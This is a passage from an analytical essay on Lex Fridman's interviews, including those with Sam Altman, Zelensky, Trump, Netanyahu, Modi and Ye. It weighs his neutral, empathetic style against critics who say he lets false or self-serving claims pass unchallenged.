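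A minute later Altman called Musk one of the great builders of our time, and Fridman went further, calling him "potentially the greatest builder of all time". Fridman said Musk should just make Grok beat GPT, and he hoped the two men would have an amicable relationship "this month". He probably dislikes seeing people he admires fight and treated the lawsuit as a quarrel between friends, though a critic could call the praise deference to Musk and the remark about the lawsuit deference to Altman. Listeners had much more reason to care whether OpenAI had kept its promises than whether Altman and Musk got along.

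Fridman missed the best opening of the exchange as a result. He mentioned that the hosts of *All-In*, a podcast by four Silicon Valley insiders, worried about the precedent of a nonprofit becoming a for-profit company. Altman said he would strongly discourage startups from trying it and that most should start as ordinary businesses. "If we knew what was going to happen, we would've done that too," he added. Altman's organization had a nonprofit board, and a co-founder was suing it over its change of direction. Fridman could have asked what Altman thought the nonprofit was still for, but he brought up tax incentives.

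### The case for letting guests talk

Fridman says he is "just a fellow human being" who tries to understand other people and sometimes brings a camera. He has applied this idea even to Hitler, asking whether someone who talked to him in 1941 should empathize or push back. He said most journalists would push back to show their colleagues and people at home that they were on the right side, but that an interviewer who wanted to understand Hitler "in the full arc of history" would need to empathize.

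This argument has some merit. Guests who expect an attack come with prepared lines, and historians would be glad to have a long, unguarded conversation with almost any major figure of the past. But historians already know what the person did, whereas people listening to an interview with Hitler in 1941 would have needed to know which of his statements were false. An interviewer can also empathize with a guest while challenging him, because the way someone reacts to an objection is part of how he thinks. Fridman got one of Altman's more thoughtful answers by telling him that OpenAI's progress looked like a series of leaps.

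Manolis Kellis, a computational biologist at MIT, told the Boston Globe that Fridman is a listener who is "not pushing an agenda or trying to seem smart". Fridman calls Kellis a friend in the introduction to the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Manolis Kellis*, so Kellis isn't neutral, but his description is convincing for interviews with scientists. A biologist explaining the origin of life wants listeners to understand it, and the listeners want the same, so a patient host helps both. The head of an AI company may also want customers, investors and lenient regulators, and when the interview touches on those interests, a patient host may serve the guest better than the audience.

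Sunkara offered a broader defense, telling Crowell that there is "just as much value" in letting people talk at length as in a combative interview. He had been a guest and liked the experience, but as a socialist he has no obvious reason to want technology executives treated kindly. Even McHugh says listeners can gain some insights from the show.

Lopatto's article on Bezos is a useful test of Sunkara's view, because she learned a lot from an interview she considered soft. She noticed that Bezos's remarks about leadership implicitly contrasted him with Musk, and thought this might appeal to officials who award space contracts. But she had to supply facts that Bezos didn't mention. He said there was room in space for many winners, but Lopatto pointed out that his company had sued the government over a NASA contract awarded to SpaceX, and lost. He said he often speaks last in meetings to avoid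 swaying his subordinates, but she recalled that he had also asked people, "Are you lazy or just incompetent?"

Sunkara is therefore right about what guests reveal, but too optimistic about who will notice. Long, friendly interviews are most informative to people who already know the subject. PJ Media accepts that guests can say untrue things on the show with little pushback, and considers this a fair trade-off with someone like Bezos but not with the rapper Kanye West. Lopatto's examples suggest that the lack of pushback can be a bigger problem with a polished businessman, because listeners are less likely to suspect that he has left anything out.

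Fridman could supply some of the missing context without becoming combative. In 2019 he used his introduction to tell listeners where he and Musk disagreed. Before the 2024 interview with Altman, he could have taken ten seconds to read out the board's stated reason for dismissing Altman. Instead, he introduced OpenAI as perhaps "the very company that will build AGI". A guest has no reason to become guarded over an introduction he hasn't heard, so the need for empathy doesn't explain why Fridman left out the board's reason.

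At the end of a July 2025 interview with Hassabis, Fridman talked about "being attacked online from all sides" and said it had been rough on him mentally. In a post, he made a similar complaint about reactions to his conversations with world leaders, apologized for his mistakes, and said he sometimes does more than 100 hours of research for a conversation. The Deep Dive's *Breaking Down The Hate On Lex Fridman* noted that he didn't identify a particular error in the post.

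Before another episode, Fridman denied "audience capture", the tendency of hosts to tell listeners what they want to hear, arguing that groups across the political spectrum attack him equally. That is some evidence that he doesn't cater to one party, but it has little bearing on whether he goes easy on AI executives, because the worry is that he is too close to his guests. His preparation isn't much of a defense either, because the more research he does, the less likely it is that he didn't know about the board's accusation or Altman's stake in Helion.

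### Whether established reporters press harder

Professional journalists aren't always tougher on AI executives than Fridman is. In May 2025 Roula Khalaf, the editor of the Financial Times, interviewed Altman over lunch at his farm in California. The Spectator's *Why do journalists go easy on Sam Altman?* called her approach "clueless" and her doubts "softball skepticism". Khalaf described Altman chopping garlic for pasta and quoted him calling his work "the coolest, most important job maybe in history". She raised OpenAI's use of other people's intellectual property, but didn't mention the lawsuits that the Authors Guild and the New York Times had brought over it. She acknowledged that OpenAI had licensing deals with publishers, including her own paper.

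The Spectator's writer is strongly hostile to AI, and some of the complaints are about subjects Khalaf didn't cover, such as cheating in schools. Lunch with an editor is also an unlikely setting for an accountability interview. But Fridman doesn't claim to conduct accountability interviews either, and anyone who excuses Khalaf because of the format should probably excuse him too.

Karl Bode, a freelance reporter, makes the access argument about the press. In *The Problem with "CEO Said a Thing" Journalism w/ Karl Bode*, a 2026 episode of Tech Won't Save Us, a podcast critical of the industry, he says that chief executives pick reporters who "won't really push them". He also complains that many articles repeat an executive's prediction without a paragraph from an academic who doubts it. His claims are sweeping, and he offers anecdotes more than evidence, but he makes an exception for the New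 Yorker's investigation of Altman, which he calls excellent.

Investigations like that are the established press's main advantage over Fridman. In a live interview, a reporter can sound much like him. Sorkin, for example, introduced Musk as the richest and perhaps the most consequential person in the world. But a magazine can also have reporters question former colleagues, read documents, and publish what the executive would have preferred to leave out. Fridman's listeners get only the guest's account, unless a later guest contradicts it.

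## Neutrality with political leaders: Zelensky, Putin and others

In *Current Affairs* in January 2023, Nathan J. Robinson criticized Fridman's neutrality, but more generously than most critics of the show. He wrote that Fridman isn't an ideologue and seems to genuinely want to understand people on the left, such as the linguist Noam Chomsky. But he thought the show favored guests from the right, and that a host who adopts a "posture of neutrality" ends up letting false and harmful claims pass without a proper challenge.

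A host can be neutral between people without being neutral about facts. He can give rivals the same courtesy and decline to say which of them is good, without treating a claim he could check as just one side's view. For example, someone who interviews the leaders of two countries at war can be courteous to both and still tell listeners which country invaded the other.

Fridman mostly defends neutrality between people. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Volodymyr Zelenskyy*, he says that drawing a line between good and evil on a map is easier than seeing it in every human being. That is a reason to be humble about judging people, but it doesn't justify leaving a president's false statement unchallenged. To catch false statements, he says he trusts "the intelligence of the listener" to notice when a guest is talking nonsense.

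Robinson answers this kind of defense in a later Current Affairs essay, *Rise of the Idiot Interviewer*. The Nelk Boys, a group of YouTube pranksters, had interviewed the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and then said viewers should form their own opinions. Robinson replied that people can judge only from what they have heard, and that politicians are very good at misleading them. His point is strongest when a claim depends on outside knowledge. Listeners may be able to tell that a guest is vain or evasive, but few will know what a country's constitution says about wartime elections.

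### The Zelensky interview

Fridman released his conversation with Volodymyr Zelensky, the president of Ukraine, on January 5, 2025. Russia had launched its full-scale invasion almost three years earlier, and Donald Trump, who had promised to end the war, was two weeks from returning to office. Fridman has family ties to both countries. His parents come from Kyiv and Kharkiv, and he lived in Kyiv and Moscow as a child. He told listeners that he wanted to understand Zelensky and "do all I can to push for peace", and that he planned to interview Vladimir Putin in Moscow.

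Fridman's introduction wasn't neutral about the basic facts. He said that Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and began the full-scale invasion in 2022. He was vaguer about the ceasefires between those dates. He said they had all failed "in part or in whole" but didn't say who had broken them, which turned out to be the most important fact about them for Zelensky.

Fridman began by asking Zelensky to speak Russian, the only language both men spoke fluently. He worried that an interpreter's delay of two or three seconds would hide Zelensky's wit. Zelensky refused to conduct the whole interview in Russian. He said that Russia had attacked with 73 missiles and more than 100 drones that day, and that the people attacking Ukraine spoke Russian and claimed to be defending Russian speakers. He also said that his appeals to Russians in their language had achieved "zero effect".

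Fridman also hoped that a conversation in Russian would rebut the claim that Ukraine has banned the language. "This is not true", Zelensky interrupted. Fridman's idea was friendly to Ukraine, but he could simply have said that the claim was false. In the end each man used whichever language he liked.

*President Zelensky Exposed Lex Fridman's Own Bias on Ukraine*, a hostile review in the British news site Byline Times, says Fridman was "genuinely puzzled" that Zelensky wouldn't speak the aggressor's language for his convenience. That isn't quite fair, because Fridman told Zelensky he understood it was painful. He seems to have grasped the objection but thought a livelier conversation was worth the pain. Ukrainians would feel most of that pain, so it is easy to see why the request annoyed them.

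### Talking to Putin

The two men disagreed most about negotiations. Zelensky called Putin "deaf by his very nature", and Fridman replied that "we still need to talk". Zelensky said it was naive to think Putin wanted to end the war. In Paris in December 2019, he and Putin had agreed on a ceasefire and a prisoner exchange, with the leaders of France and Germany present. According to Zelensky, the other side was killing Ukrainians again about a month later, and after a few more months the Russians stopped answering his calls.

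This was why Zelensky wanted security guarantees before any new ceasefire. Fridman could have tested this reasoning by asking whether Ukraine had kept its side of the 2019 agreement, or what outside monitors had found. Instead he called the war's effect on children a tragedy and repeated that "we must find a path to peace". He then asked what the path was. Zelensky proposed NATO membership covering the territory Ukraine controls, along with more weapons and continued sanctions on Russia.

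Fridman kept pressing Zelensky for alternatives. He asked about guarantees without NATO, about admitting both Russia and Ukraine to the alliance, and about partnerships with countries such as India and Saudi Arabia that could punish new aggression. This exchange counts against the view that Fridman never follows up. His questions also led Zelensky to argue, unexpectedly, that NATO membership would protect Russia as well, by restraining bereaved Ukrainians who might otherwise cross the border for revenge.

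When Fridman asked about guaranteeing Russia's security, Zelensky asked him on whose land the war was happening. He said Fridman sounded like governments that try to balance between the two sides, and that even they recognized Putin had started the war. He argued that a conversation had to begin from there. Fridman replied, "Let us nevertheless try to start in the middle".

That can be good advice for a mediator, who won't get far by asking one side to confess before the talks begin. Byline Times considers it absurd to ask the victim of an invasion how to protect the invader, but the question was legitimate because Putin would have to sign any agreement. But listeners weren't at a negotiation. To them, starting in the middle could make the claim that Russia invaded sound like part of Ukraine's bargaining position, even though Fridman had stated it as fact in his own introduction.

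Fridman was much less convincing when he made factual claims himself. Zelensky objected that Fridman talked as if Putin wanted to negotiate and Ukraine didn't. Fridman said he thought Putin was ready to talk. Zelensky asked, "Did you talk to him?" Fridman admitted that he never had, "but I have a feeling that he is ready, because Donald Trump is ready". He offered no evidence for this hunch, and he was presenting it to a man who had negotiated with Putin.

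### Forgiveness and love of country

Later Fridman said that an agreement would require compromise. Zelensky asked whether it was a small compromise that Putin wasn't in jail after so many murders. Fridman agreed that it wasn't, and added that "to forgive him will not be a small compromise". Zelensky replied, "No one will forgive", and asked if Fridman had children, and what he would do to someone who had killed them.

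Fridman warned Zelensky that this attitude would make it very difficult to negotiate. He said Zelensky had to see Putin as "a serious person who loves his country" and its people, even though Putin was carrying out destructive military actions. In the Kyiv Independent news report *US podcaster Fridman plans to visit Russia, interview Putin after criticizing Zelensky*, Hodunova described this as an attempt to persuade Zelensky that Putin was such a person.

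The remark began as advice about how to negotiate, but Fridman went on to defend it as a fact, so Hodunova's description is fair. Zelensky said that Putin loved only his inner circle, had sent 18-year-olds to die abroad, and hadn't visited Russia's Kursk region during four months of fighting there. Fridman praised Zelensky for visiting the front, then said that America had also waged terrible wars, which didn't prove that its leaders didn't love their country. That is true, but it isn't evidence that Putin loves Russia. Fridman didn't need the claim, because people can negotiate with an enemy who cares only about himself if they know what he wants and fears.

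Fridman's best question on the subject was whether Ukrainians would ever forgive Russians, and whether the two peoples would one day visit and marry each other again. Zelensky compared Russia with Germany, where later generations still apologize for a war they didn't fight, and said relations could recover after Russia had admitted its guilt. This was more hopeful than anything he said about Putin, and he probably wouldn't have said it to an interviewer who asked only about the front line.

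### Whether he was unprepared and biased

Byline Times says that Fridman was ill prepared and that his questions showed bias. There is some evidence that he lacked relevant facts. He told listeners that Ukraine's elections had been "delayed and delayed and delayed", and Zelensky corrected him, saying that the country had postponed them once because its constitution forbids elections under martial law. Fridman may have been thinking of parliament's repeated extensions of martial law, but he should have said so if he was.

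After the interview, Fridman said that he had spoken to hundreds of people in Ukraine since 2022, read about ten relevant books and skimmed some 20 more, and listened to hundreds of hours of Zelensky's supporters and critics. He also said that his memory for specific facts, names and quotes is "terrible", and that this can make him sound unprepared. But an interviewer also needs specific facts when a president says something doubtful. Robinson recommends the approach of the broadcaster Mehdi Hasan, who brings evidence to produce when a guest says something false, and Fridman could do this with a page of notes.

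The charge of bias is harder to sustain. Byline Times treats Fridman's questions about corruption and suspended elections as falsehoods from Russian propaganda. But Zelensky said it would be "lying" to claim that Ukraine had no corruption, and Americans who were paying for weapons had good reason to ask about it. Fridman arguably didn't press hard enough. Zelensky said that the United States had approved about $177 billion in aid, that Ukraine had received less than half, and that anyone who found the rest would "find corruption". Fridman didn't point out that such a gap doesn't show theft, since governments can approve money long before they spend it and can spend some of it at home replacing the weapons they give away.

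Fridman was even gentler when he asked who was really in power in Ukraine. He mentioned oligarchs, American politicians and Andriy Yermak, the head of Zelensky's office, then said he had learned that "actually nobody controls you" and asked Zelensky to explain why. In November 2025 Yermak resigned after anti-corruption investigators searched his home.

Another complaint was that the English dub distorted a remark Zelensky made about corruption. Such a mistake would be unsurprising, because the speakers switched constantly between three languages and the translators, who relied partly on AI, had hours to do work that Fridman thought deserved weeks. He later said he regretted not putting enough time into choosing the translators. The English transcript is also partly a translation, so readers can't use it to check the dub's accuracy.

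Many of the questions that angered Ukrainians also gave Zelensky a chance to answer claims that Americans had heard elsewhere. Fridman asked how he could convince people like Trump and Elon Musk that the aid was going to the war. Zelensky replied that Ukraine had mostly received weapons, not money, and that soldiers short of arms would kill anyone who sold them. The interview had almost four million views within days, and even Byline Times calls it very important because the format let Zelensky respond at length. But sceptical listeners had only his word for much of this. Fridman could have made the rebuttals more convincing by checking a few of them and telling listeners what he found.

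Critics accuse Fridman both of challenging powerful guests too little and of challenging Zelensky too much. These complaints are compatible if the problem is which subjects he presses guests on. He pressed Zelensky hard on negotiating, which was Fridman's own cause, and much less on claims that Fridman needed detailed knowledge to challenge. But some critics would probably have minded his persistence less if he had pressed Putin the same way.

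### The "crude words" and the plan to see Putin

On January 19, two weeks after releasing the interview, Fridman posted a video in which he regretted Zelensky's "crude words" about Putin. Hodunova reports that he said they wouldn't help negotiations. In the interview, Zelensky had sworn several times, called Putin a killer, and described him as standing "bare-assed" while lecturing about ancient tribes, a reference to Putin's interview with the American broadcaster Tucker Carlson. Fridman had noticed that the interpreter skipped "bare-assed" and asked for a translation.

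Fridman's later regret is hard to reconcile with his case for empathy, which is that guests open up when the host doesn't attack them. Zelensky did open up, and he expressed anger. Fridman was trying to mediate as well as interview, and the two roles conflicted here. A mediator might reasonably wish Zelensky had kept his anger to himself, but listeners learned something from it about how he saw Putin and how far away a settlement was.

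He also hoped to interview Putin, so critics could suspect him of protecting his access. On Joe Rogan's podcast on January 22, he said he would travel to Russia, that he accepted the risks, and that the goal was "just to push for peace". He gave no date and didn't say whether the Russian authorities had agreed, and the Kremlin had not commented when Hodunova wrote. Byline Times doubted that he would ever get the interview, and by December 2026 there was still no sign that it had happened. If he criticized Zelensky to please Putin, it doesn't seem to have gotten him the interview. A wish to keep talks alive explains the criticism at least as well.

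The fairest test of Fridman's neutrality isn't possible unless he interviews Putin. He urged Zelensky to consider Russia's security, to compromise, and to think well enough of Putin to negotiate with him. An even-handed host would have to press Putin just as persistently about Ukraine's security and the 2019 ceasefire.

### Trump, Netanyahu and Modi

Fridman's interviews with other leaders suggest that he is more inconsistent than neutral. When Trump came on the show in September 2024 and called his election opponent, Kamala Harris, a communist, Fridman objected that many listeners didn't think she was one. Trump then called her a Marxist, and Fridman replied that her father was a Marxist. That was also false, according to CJR, which cited a New Yorker reporter's conversation with the father. Fridman was right to challenge Trump, but he made this error because he didn't know the facts.

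Robinson found the same interview worse on policy. When Fridman brought up Project 2025, a detailed conservative plan for the next Republican administration, Trump interrupted to say he had nothing to do with it, and Fridman moved on. Current Affairs suggests that Fridman should have gone through the plan and asked Trump which parts he would promise not to carry out. That would have been a good follow-up because it didn't depend on proving that Trump was lying, and listeners could have compared his answers with what he did in office. Trump went on to appoint several of the plan's architects. Robinson credits Fridman with hinting that he was sceptical of Trump's claims of widespread fraud in the 2020 election, but says Fridman hadn't done the research to refute them.

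Fridman was more critical of Netanyahu in the introduction to their 2023 interview than in parts of the conversation. He told listeners that the Israeli government's judicial reform sought to weaken the Supreme Court "in a bold accumulation of power", a criticism that most of Netanyahu's supporters would reject. But when Netanyahu defended Israeli settlements in the West Bank by saying that the settlers had a right to their "ancestral homeland", Fridman said nothing, according to CJR. An ancestral tie to a place doesn't settle who may live there now or who governs it, and Palestinians also have ancestral ties to the West Bank.

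Fridman was even quieter in his March 2025 interview with Narendra Modi, the prime minister of India. Modi called the RSS, the Hindu-nationalist movement in which he began his career, a "sacred organization". CJR, which blames the movement for countless mob attacks on religious minorities, says that Fridman nodded along. A listener who had never heard of the RSS would have learned only Modi's description of it. Modi praised Fridman's sincerity and said he seemed to be trying to understand India, "rather than simply interviewing me".

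Fridman's 2022 interview with the rapper Ye, formerly Kanye West, shows that he can contradict a guest plainly. The Forward, a Jewish American newspaper, reports that he tried several times to counter Ye's antisemitism. When Ye said that the phrase "Jewish media" was redundant, Fridman compared the remark to Nazi propaganda. He called another claim, about Jewish control of Black entertainers, "a dog whistle" and explained how it could lead angry people to act. Robinson has said of this interview that a host has probably done badly if an antisemite isn't angry with him by the end. By that standard Fridman did reasonably well, since Ye shouted "I don't trust you!" at him. Fridman, who is Jewish and has read a great deal about Nazi Germany, may find it easier to recognize falsehoods on a subject he knows and cares about.

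### Using one guest to answer another

Sometimes Fridman leaves the correction to a later guest. In 2022 he interviewed the film director Oliver Stone, who had made a sympathetic series of interviews with Putin. Later that year Fridman interviewed Stephen Kotkin, a historian and biographer of Stalin, who responded to Stone's view of Putin. An expert like Kotkin can give a much fuller answer than a host can when interrupting. But Stone didn't have to defend his claims against Kotkin's objections, and people who listened only to Stone's interview didn't hear them.

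The Zelensky interview partly served the same purpose, because some of Fridman's earlier guests, Hodunova notes, had portrayed Ukraine as a corrupt country intent on escalating the war. Zelensky could answer them from experience. But as the president of a country at war, he needed listeners to take his side, so he had much more reason to slant his account than a historian like Kotkin did.
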